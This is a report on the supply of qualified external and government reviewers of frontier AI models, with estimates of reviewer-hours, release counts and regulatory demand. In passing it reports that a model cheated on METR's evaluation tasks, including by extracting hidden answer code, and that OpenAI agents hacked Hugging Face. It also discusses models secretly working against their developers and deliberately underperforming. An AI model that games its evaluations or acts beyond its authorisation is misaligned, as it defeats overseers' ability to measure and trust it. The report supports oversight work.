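# The supply of qualified external and government reviewers of frontier AI models

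## What an outside review of a frontier model involves and who is qualified to do it

An outside review of a frontier model is an assessment of one of the most capable AI systems by people who do not work for the company that trained it. The practice is new, and Andrew Freedman, who heads the non-profit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations worldwide do it.

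A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Where to draw the line is a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any system no more than a year behind the best one on a broad set of capability tests. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. A model generation is a newly trained model that succeeds an earlier one, whether or not the developer releases it. Loosening a filter or adding a tool does not create a new generation, though either change can alter the risk enough to make an old test result misleading.

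A reviewer is a person outside the developer who can competently assess a frontier model or the developer's safety claims about it. Some reviewers work in national institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the standards agency NIST. Others work for independent evaluators, which are non-profit or commercial organisations outside government that test models or check developers' claims. Some also work in universities.

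### Kinds of review, from shallow to deep

What separates one kind of review from another is mostly how much the developer lets the reviewer see.

Capability testing needs the least. The reviewer sends tasks to the model through an interface, much as a customer's software would, and measures what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, covers four techniques:

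- Automated question sets, which a language model grades against rubrics that domain experts wrote.
- Agent tests, in which the tester wraps the model in software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, for example to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.
- Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model at length for help with a harmful task.
- Uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

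This produces a set of scores, which are compared with those of humans or earlier models, and a judgement about whether the model can do something dangerous. When outsiders do this work before the public release, it is called a pre-deployment evaluation. The institute's staff thought the science was too young for such tests to certify a model as safe. That has not changed much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in September 2026 that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested.

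Safeguard testing examines the protections around the model, which include its trained refusals and the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The reviewer tries to get past them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, the reviewer should get the model with its real safeguards in place, a list of weaknesses the developer already knows about, and the policy that defines forbidden content. The reviewer then reports which attacks worked and roughly how much skill they took. A successful attack is firm evidence, but failure to find one is weaker evidence because even expert teams miss methods that someone else finds after release.

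Reviewers can also check a developer's written risk report, in which the developer argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. They read the unredacted report and any supporting material the developer shares, possibly without ever using the model, and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, has done this for Anthropic more than once. For the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a first version and then a revised one, and documented the differences between its two reviews. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low catastrophic risk. This was a judgment of the argument and does not by itself mean that the risk was high. Such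 reviews are limited because documents record what a company intends to do, which may differ from what it does.

An embedded evaluator sees a developer's practices more closely by working inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Anthropic has announced such an arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive has said he is interested in one. Embedding can be brief; *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) mentions a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. The evaluator produces findings about how the company behaves, including what it does with models it has not released. A company-level review is similarly broad, a periodic review of a developer's models and practices together that is not tied to one release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that AI agents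 working inside those four companies would act against their developers' intentions.

Outside reviewers can investigate incidents, as they did after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to form their own understanding of what the agents had done. They published a report with a statement on what OpenAI had redacted. According to The Decoder, METR wants fuller investigations that first establish the facts (which models, which safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed) and then trace the behaviour to its causes, perhaps to particular training runs. That requires deep access to the developer's records and, by METR's estimate, possibly weeks or months.

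### How much a review lets anyone conclude

Two honest reviews of the same model can deserve very different degrees of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to mark the difference. A level measures confidence in a finding, whether the finding is good or bad, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
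|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of testing through an interface, some internal documents, and company statements largely on trust | Whether standard tests bring out dangerous abilities in one system, and whether its basic safeguards fail | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that departs from the documents; hidden systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to model internals, safety documents, decision records and staff | Whether the company did what it claims in the areas the auditor sampled | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
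| AAL-3, high | Years of full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Whether the company has misstated anything material or hidden a major training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Whether the company is keeping its commitments, even if it is actively trying to cheat | Evasion methods and cryptographic flaws that nobody yet knows about |

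Capability testing through an interface is AAL-1 work. Reading an unredacted safety argument and interviewing staff are AAL-2 methods, but a review that uses only one of them does not reach AAL-2. At that level, the auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own tests and looks beyond the single model. Brundage and colleagues consider this wider scope important because of what they call abstraction errors. An auditor who assesses the flagship product correctly can still misjudge the company, which may also be running a riskier internal version with wider permissions.

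They consider AAL-1 the highest level of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets.

Of the top two levels, AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 looked infeasible, partly for technical reasons. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor has to account for where the company's computing power went, which Brundage and colleagues consider hard to do well. AAL-4 would also need hardware that can prove what it ran and records that nobody can alter undetected. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK institute on a related technique, evaluations inside sealed hardware that protects both sides' secrets,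 but so far only on small systems that are not in production.

The remaining obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 calls for accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company they audit, and for an oversight body with the power to inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues are still urging policymakers to create that body. AAL-4 probably needs governments to take part. They estimate that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they call these dates "uncertain" and assume large investments soon.

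### Who counts as qualified

A qualified review team needs machine-learning engineering, skill at drawing out a model's full ability, and specialist knowledge of the danger in question.

Tests cannot run without the engineering work. Long agent tests can break in ways that are easy to miss, such as a tool timing out or the model refusing an early step, and the model will then look incapable unless someone reads the logs and finds the fault.

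The second skill is elicitation. A model that fails a task when simply asked may succeed once the tester rewrites the request, trains it further on similar tasks, bypasses its safeguards, or builds software that gives it tools and repeated attempts. A tester who stops too early will report that the model cannot do something that a determined user later gets it to do. Staff at the UK institute wrote in their early account that they were a long way from being able to claim they had found the limit of a model's abilities.

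Reviewers need specialist knowledge of biology and chemistry to assess weapons risks, offensive security to assess cyberattack risks, and alignment research (the study of whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to assess the risks of deception and loss of control.

The European Union has put some of this in writing. The European Commission (2025), in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the safety part concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Developers who sign commit, with exceptions, to using outside evaluators. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has three conditions for an adequately qualified one:

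1. significant domain expertise for the risk under test, together with technical skill and experience in evaluating models;
2. appropriate internal and external information security protocols;
3. an agreement to protect commercially confidential information, if the evaluator needs access to it.

Appendix 3.4 also lists indicative qualifications for evaluation teams. One is a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk. Another is having designed an evaluation method for that risk that is either published and peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

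These standards are loose. A molecular biologist with a new doctorate has one of the indicative qualifications, but she does not meet the first condition of Appendix 3.5 until she has experience in evaluating models. The two appendices do not require a licence or an examination, so they create no register from which to count qualified people.

The first condition also ties expertise to a particular risk, and the Code specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Expertise in one does not qualify a reviewer in another. A security engineer can run a biology question set but cannot easily tell whether it measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of textbook microbiology. A biologist has the same difficulty telling whether a hacking exercise tests real attack skills or only puzzle-solving. Neither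 has much training in spotting a model that underperforms on purpose. Subject expertise matters even more in safeguard testing, because an attacker with chemical training may get a request past a filter by using a different notation for a compound, which would not occur to most programmers.

The Frontier Model Forum describes the combination of deep AI knowledge with biosecurity or cybersecurity expertise as rare, and thinks it needs its own training programmes. Brundage and colleagues expect review organisations to cope by subcontracting, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole review. Subcontracting lets several teams share a biologist, but it doesn't increase the number of qualified biologists.

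Requiring independence further reduces the number of people qualified to review frontier models. Many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all could leave too few people. They propose instead to bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and to require everyone else to disclose theirs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, made the same point about careers, telling NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably already had professional contact with the companies.

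### From people to reviews

How many reviews a pool of qualified people can complete follows from simple arithmetic:

**reviews per year = people × share of time spent reviewing × working hours per year ÷ hours per review**

"People" means reviewers, not an organisation's managers, lawyers or office staff. The share of time is below one because reviewers also build new tests, do research and advise officials. "Hours per review" is measured in reviewer-hours, and one reviewer-hour is one hour of work by one reviewer.

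Suppose, for illustration, that ten reviewers each work 1,600 hours a year and spend half that time on reviews, and that a review takes 2,000 reviewer-hours. The team has 8,000 hours available and can complete four reviews a year. But if only one of the ten is a biologist and every review needs 400 hours of a biologist's time, her 800 available hours limit the team to two reviews a year, and hiring five more engineers would not add a third. Because specialists in one field cannot replace those in another, capacity has to be calculated separately for each specialism, and the lowest result is the number of reviews the team can complete.

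The formula gives throughput, the number of reviews the pool can complete in a year. Review duration is the calendar time from the start of a review to its finding. A team that runs three reviews at a time, each lasting three months, completes twelve a year. More staff would let that team run a fourth review at the same time, but may do little for a developer that wants a finding in two weeks, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. For example, nobody can analyse a long agent test until it has finished running.

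## How many reviewer-hours a review takes

Organisations rarely publish how many hours a review took. Some publish how many people worked on a review and for how long, and multiplying people by weeks by 40 hours gives a rough estimate of the hours.

METR has published the number of reviewers and the time they spent for two exercises inside AI companies. In the first, reported in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which comes to 120 reviewer-hours. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, reported in October 2026, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee each spent three weeks, for a total of 240 reviewer-hours.

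In a much larger engagement that is only beginning, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Apollo is one of four outside assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026. Six people working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks would spend about 4,100 hours.

For most reviews of a single model, only the duration is public. Without a headcount, a duration gives only the hours that one full-time reviewer would have worked. miclchen collected the published durations in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and only spot-checked them, so individual entries may be wrong.

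The numbers of people and review lengths in the table below are published figures. The hours are calculated from them, at 40 hours a week or eight hours a working day. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Engagement | Subject | People | Length | Implied reviewer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Company practices | 1 | 3 weeks | 120 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, October 2026 | Company practices | 2 | 3 weeks | 240 |
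| Apollo Research at OpenAI, planned | Company practices | 6 | 4 months | about 4,100 |
| Transluce at OpenAI, planned | Company practices | — | 6 weeks | 240 per person |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Practices of four companies | — | 18 weeks | 720 per person |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Incident | 3 | 6 days on site, 4 weeks in all | 144 on site, 480 if full-time throughout |
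| METR on GPT-5, 2025 | One model | — | 3 weeks | 120 per person |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | One model | — | 2 weeks | 80 per person |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | One model | — | — | — |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | One model | — | — | — |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, April 2026 | One model | — | 8 days (6 working days) | 48 per person |
| UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | One model | — | 8 days (6 working days) | 48 per person |
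| UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | One model | — | 3 working days | 24 per person |

### Reviews of one model

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 has the fullest public timetable. METR received a first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had preliminary findings ten days after it first got access. For two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that METR's work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it spanned three weeks. These figures agree only if OpenAI was counting working days.

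METR (2026) published no headcount or duration in its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but the summary does show where reviewers' time goes. METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result therefore depended on what METR did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

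- If they counted as failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours.
- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error.
- If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

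Running such tasks takes mostly computer time, but reviewers must judge whether the model cheated on the ones it passed, which takes longer when a model cheats more. The reviewer-hours per review may therefore rise from one model generation to the next even if the tasks stay the same.

The evaluation also drew on OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for its earlier Frontier Risk Report, so METR did not have to start learning about the company from scratch. A new evaluator would probably need more hours to learn as much.

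*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists the Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation among METR's model evaluations, with a date and the word "partnership" but no staffing figures. If, for illustration, METR put two to four people on each of its two 2026 evaluations for two to three weeks, each evaluation would have taken 160 to 480 reviewer-hours.

The uncertainty is even wider for the UK AI Security Institute. The lengths of two of its tests are public, but miclchen's collection has no headcount for either. The Claude Opus 4.5 test would have taken 144 reviewer-hours with three people or 480 with ten. With the same team sizes, the Claude Opus 4.6 test would have taken 72 or 240. The US centre had a one-week window for each model, which for Opus 4.5 included at least two or three days of red teaming.

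A test that lasts only a few weeks can still take many reviewer-hours. The only headcount in the collection is for Microsoft's AI red team, which had more than 70 experts probe GPT-5 over several weeks. This was not an independent review, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. If each of the 70 spent just one 40-hour week on it, the exercise took 2,800 hours, more than twenty times as many as METR's exercise at Anthropic.

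These figures also cover only part of a full review. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-5.5 on biology, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software and AI research tasks. A developer that wanted outside findings on all four of the risks specified in the EU's Code of Practice would need several such teams, and the total would include all their hours. The Code also treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most of these risks and most testing methods, which is 160 hours for each full-time person. All the single-model tests in the table with a known length took less than 20 business days.

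### Reviews of a company's practices

METR's two monitoring exercises each examined one kind of safeguard at one company. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is broader, and according to thezvi it will test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to do so.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring such behaviour out.
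3. Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

That is about 1,000 reviewer-hours per claim if split evenly. This figure comes from a plan and assumes that all six people work full time throughout.

Even 4,100 hours will not cover the whole company. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI addresses whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. In another of the four, Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a follow-on of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would add 320 hours per person to the first 240. Mowshowitz does not give the staffing or length of the remaining two, by METR and by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

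The Frontier Risk Report had a wider scope, with one team assessing four companies. Its lead writer describes 18 weeks of work, or 720 hours for each person working full time. METR's assessment window opened on 16 February 2026 and the report came out about 13 weeks later, on 19 May, so the 18 weeks probably include earlier preparation.

Much of that time went into steps that a test of a single model does not include. METR collected non-public information from each company, prepared a private report for each and got each company's approval for what it could disclose. It then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The evidence included results from six benchmarks, four of them METR's own. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it also included results from eight open-ended challenge tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

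The estimate depends heavily on team size, which is purely an assumption. If five people worked full-time, the report took 3,600 hours, or 900 per company. If ten did, it took 7,200 hours, or 1,800 per company. Both figures are well below Apollo's total for a single company, which is plausible because METR could reuse the same tasks and much of the same analysis across all four companies.

METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its release. Company-wide assessments may also use reviewers' time better, since one review can cover every model a company is running, including unreleased ones. But the Frontier Risk Report was about AI agents acting without permission, so it did not replace a biologist's tests of whether a new model helps with weapons.

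Reviewer-hours are harder to estimate for reviews of a developer's own risk report, because only the calendar length of these reviews is public, not their staffing. Anthropic shared a version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 with METR (2026) on 11 February 2026, and METR published its review 29 days later, on 12 March. One person working full time throughout would have spent about 170 hours. The actual total could be lower, because reviewers wait while a company revises its text, or higher if several people read the report. METR's next review covered Anthropic's section on automated research, and METR saved some effort on it by using non-public information it already had from a previous review.

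### An investigation that outgrew its plan

The Hugging Face investigation is the only engagement in the table whose staffing and full timetable, from agreement to publication, are both public. It also shows how far a review can overrun.

The agreement with OpenAI was for three people to spend two days on site, or 48 hours, but the review ended up taking 144 hours on site. Wijk and colleagues worked there from the evening of 29 July 2026 to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August to run more experiments and ask how it had assembled the data. During that visit they found that the roughly 285 agent transcripts they had been given held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%. They returned on 15 and 16 August for a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and led them to expand and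 revise the report substantially.

Those hours do not include most of the writing. The three drafted the report elsewhere, revised it in rounds of redactions and comments from OpenAI, and published it on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement. If all three worked on it full time for those four weeks, they spent 480 hours in total. They may have worked less than full time while they waited several days for OpenAI's comments on one draft, and more in busy weeks, since the last visit fell on a weekend.

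The question they answered was also narrow, and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR estimated that a full investigation would take weeks or months, which suggests it would need considerably more than 480 hours.

### What the hours leave out

The hours spent building tests are the largest omission. METR already had a finished set of tasks when it began evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, and no figure for that review includes the hours it had spent creating them. A reviewer who has access to a model but no suitable tests may have nothing to report. Apollo examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 but gave no formal assessment, because developing the experiments would have taken significant time. Reusing a test spreads the hours spent building it over many reviews, but only until models learn to cheat on it or become too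 capable for it to measure.

Reviewers also spend time negotiating. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive pledged to take in embedded evaluators, and the company signed its first agreements nine weeks later. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a second, broader monitoring assessment but have not settled its scope. Lawyers and managers do some of this work, but a technical expert has to judge whether the access offered is enough to answer the review's question.

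The developer's own staff put in hours too. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers while the company's own investigation was still under way. OpenAI staff also collected data that Wijk's team requested, and one researcher helped the team check records that were not in its dataset. METR thanked staff at all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report for substantial effort. This work does not draw on the pool of outside reviewers, but it can slow a review because the reviewers have to wait for staff to answer.

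A review also has computing costs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts. That is roughly $2,800 for each of the 144 hours the three spent on site. They think the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without the agents. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but developers have given it access and usage credits. An evaluator without such credits would have to pay for the computing or read fewer transcripts.

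### Three working values

Three values cover most of this evidence. Each is for one team examining one subject and excludes time spent building tests or negotiating access. The ranges are judgements, and nobody has measured them.

| Working value | Reviewer-hours | Engagement behind it | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light review | 120 | METR at Anthropic: one person, three weeks | 50 to 250 |
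| Standard review | 480 | Hugging Face investigation: three people, four weeks | 150 to 1,000 |
| Deep review | 4,100 | Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people, four months | 2,000 to 6,000 |

In a light review, one or two people work on a narrow question. The low end of the range is one person working through an eight-day test window, and the high end is the two-person exercise at OpenAI. The 120-hour figure is the best supported of the three values because METR has published both the headcount and the length.

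The standard value represents testing one model for one kind of risk and writing up the result. It is based on an incident investigation, which is an imperfect match, but no single-model test in the table has a public headcount. Three people testing a model for the Code's 20 business days would also need 480 hours, which makes the figure reasonable, though the team of three is again an assumption. The low end of the range counts only the time on site at OpenAI, and the high end allows for a team of six. Covering all four of the Code's risks at this depth would take 1,920 hours, or somewhat less if the teams shared their engineering work.

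A deep review, which examines a company's practices, takes as many hours as 34 light reviews. If Apollo's six people spend only half their time on the assessment, it will take about 2,000 hours. If preparation and writing add 50% to the planned hours, it will take about 6,000 hours. The assessment could take more than 6,000 hours, since the Hugging Face investigation took three times as many days on site as planned.

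## How many reviews releases, laws and pledges call for

Some reviews are due when a developer releases a model, and others when a set time has passed since the last review. The number of reviews of the first kind depends on the release cadence, which is how many new frontier models developers release in a given period.

### Counting releases

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one capability index and publishes a table of models' scores and release dates. The table ends in June 2026, so the counts below, which are this report's own tallies from Epoch's data, cover July 2025 to June 2026.

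| Developer | New whole-number versions or new model lines | Releases that beat the developer's own previous best | All separately named models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| xAI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **18** | **36** |

The first column is too narrow because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 but leaves out upgrades such as GPT-5.5. Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-5.5 scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The last column is too broad because it includes small and specialised models such as GPT-5.4 nano, which are less capable than models the same company already sells.

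The middle column is the most useful for counting reviews. It counts a release if its best model scored higher than anything the developer had released before. Models launched on the same day count as one release. The column still includes some small improvements, such as GPT-5 Pro, which scored only half a point more than GPT-5. But Epoch does not score every model, so 18 is best read as a minimum.

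Under the same rule, the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai add about 18 more. Their best models are less than a year behind the leaders, so they count as frontier models under Brundage and colleagues' definition. Most of these models are free to download, so a reviewer can test them without the developer's permission. The rest of this section covers only the five US developers, because all the reviews in the previous section examined their models or practices.

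A second measure is how often a new model from any developer takes the overall lead. Epoch counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. That is roughly seven new leading models a year. There were seven in the twelve months counted here, six from OpenAI and one from Google.

Reviewing only the leaders would therefore have missed every Anthropic release, including Claude Fable 5, which came within 0.3 points of the top score. Epoch warns that some differences between leaders are within the margin of error. In June 2026, the US government blocked Fable's deployment because it was worried about the model's hacking abilities, according to *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026).

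Releases also bunch together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Fable 5 12 days later. A team that spent the EU Code's 20 business days on each would have had to test both at once. The pace does not seem to have dropped since. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, shows a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, in the lead in November 2026.

### What the EU Code requires at each release

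The EU's Code of Practice is the main source of demand for reviews tied to model releases. Developers who do not sign it must still show compliance with the AI Act in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

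A developer that signs the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice must assess each model fully before putting it on the EU market. The assessment normally includes tests by independent evaluators. The tests must cover the Code's four specified risks and any other systemic risk the developer identifies.

The developer must repeat the assessment if something materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. The six-month rule adds little for the fastest companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic never went more than 11 weeks without releasing a better model in the period counted here.

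After release, the Code also requires developers to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It does not define an adequate number, so the number of reviews this duty requires cannot be calculated.

The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the AI Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs warn that hundreds of models may exceed that threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold or to consider capability as well. Training compute is already an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored about as high as GPT-5, took 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train, just under the threshold.

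### When a developer cannot find an evaluator

The Code exempts a developer from outside testing in two cases. The first applies when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must not score materially higher on general tests or on tests specific to the risk, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. Many small variants probably qualify, which is another reason not to count all 36 named models. Most of the 18 releases in the middle column probably do not qualify, because each beat its developer's previous best.

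The second case is when the developer cannot find anyone qualified. It works as follows:

1. The developer starts looking early, for example with a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.
2. It promptly notifies the evaluators it has identified.
3. If it still fails to appoint a qualified one, it may go ahead without outside tests of that risk.
4. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
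5. It must explain to the European AI Office, in its report on the model, how it met the conditions for the exemption.

A think tank called interface had recommended a rule much like this, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. One reason it gave was that the evaluation field is young. The exemption therefore deliberately allows for a shortage of reviewers.

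It also means a shortage does not have to delay a release. A developer could presumably use the exemption even if qualified evaluators exist but are all busy, since it would still have failed to appoint one. The fourth step is the main protection against abuse, but the developer decides how much the missing review matters.

The timing makes developers more likely to use the exemption. A search of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, and Anthropic's releases in the middle column came about seven weeks apart on average. A developer can avoid the problem by searching while the model is in training or by keeping an evaluator on a standing contract. The number of exemptions claimed would be a good measure of the shortage, but developers send their explanations to the AI Office, and the Code does not require a public tally.

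### American laws, proposals and pledges

US state law has so far required outside reviews on a calendar schedule. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its audit rule covers "large frontier developers", which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law firm thinks the Act reaches effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because it applies whenever a developer's models are available to users in Illinois.

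Illinois's AI safety law requires each company it covers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar transparency laws but do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

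The audit is limited to whether the company has complied with the Act's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must also publish a report that describes how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none could apparently meet this requirement by saying so.

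Part of an Illinois audit is ordinary compliance work that an accounting firm could do, such as checking that a company published its framework and reviewed it on time. Judging whether the company carried out the risk assessments in its framework takes technical knowledge, so at least some of the audit hours will come from the same pool of people who test models.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, with requirements for their expertise, methods and independence. The law may make it easier for developers to find reviewers, but it does not require them to hire any. It may also take up some reviewers' time, since the state will set up working groups to help identify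 safety standards.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would create and license similar organisations nationally. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, and say the organisations would judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They argue that "the missing piece isn't technical talent", because evaluators such as METR and Apollo, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise.

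Even if the expertise exists somewhere, there may not be enough of it for every developer, and the same article acknowledges that most frontier safety expertise is inside the companies. It says a paid market should draw experts out over time, which is plausible but would not help with reviews due in the first year or two.

The US government has also delayed releases without a specific law on reviews. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime and criticises it for not defining what makes a model safe to release. The delay was partly to give officials time to finish their own testing framework. If such delays become routine, every major US release will need government reviewers, probably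 at short notice.

| Source of demand | Status | Who is covered | What outsiders do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force, voluntary | Signatories with the most advanced models | Test for each systemic risk | Before market release, then after material changes or every six months, with exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Audit compliance with framework rules | Yearly |
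| California SB 813 | Law, effective 1 January | Developers that choose to take part | Assess models or systems | No fixed schedule |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Frontier AI companies | Judge whether safety frameworks work | Not settled |
| Embedded evaluator pledges | Voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI | Examine practices from inside | By agreement |

Pledges are harder to count than releases or laws. OpenAI's four agreements with outside assessors increase demand, but they do not commit the company to the same number next year. Until companies approved the use of their non-public information, they could leave METR's Frontier Risk Report pilot without the public knowing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to stay on good terms with companies because access is voluntary. He thinks this leads to short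 testing windows and limited access.

### Reviewing companies on a schedule

Under company-level review, the number of reviews does not depend on the number of releases. If each of five developers had a review every six months, there would be ten reviews a year, whether they released 18 models or 36. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report for this kind of schedule and tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

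The workload would still grow somewhat with the number of models, because reviewers would have more to examine in each review. But they could schedule their work months ahead, which they can't do when a release date moves or a developer gives only a few days' notice. Some testers told Axios that their time with models before release had shrunk from weeks to days.

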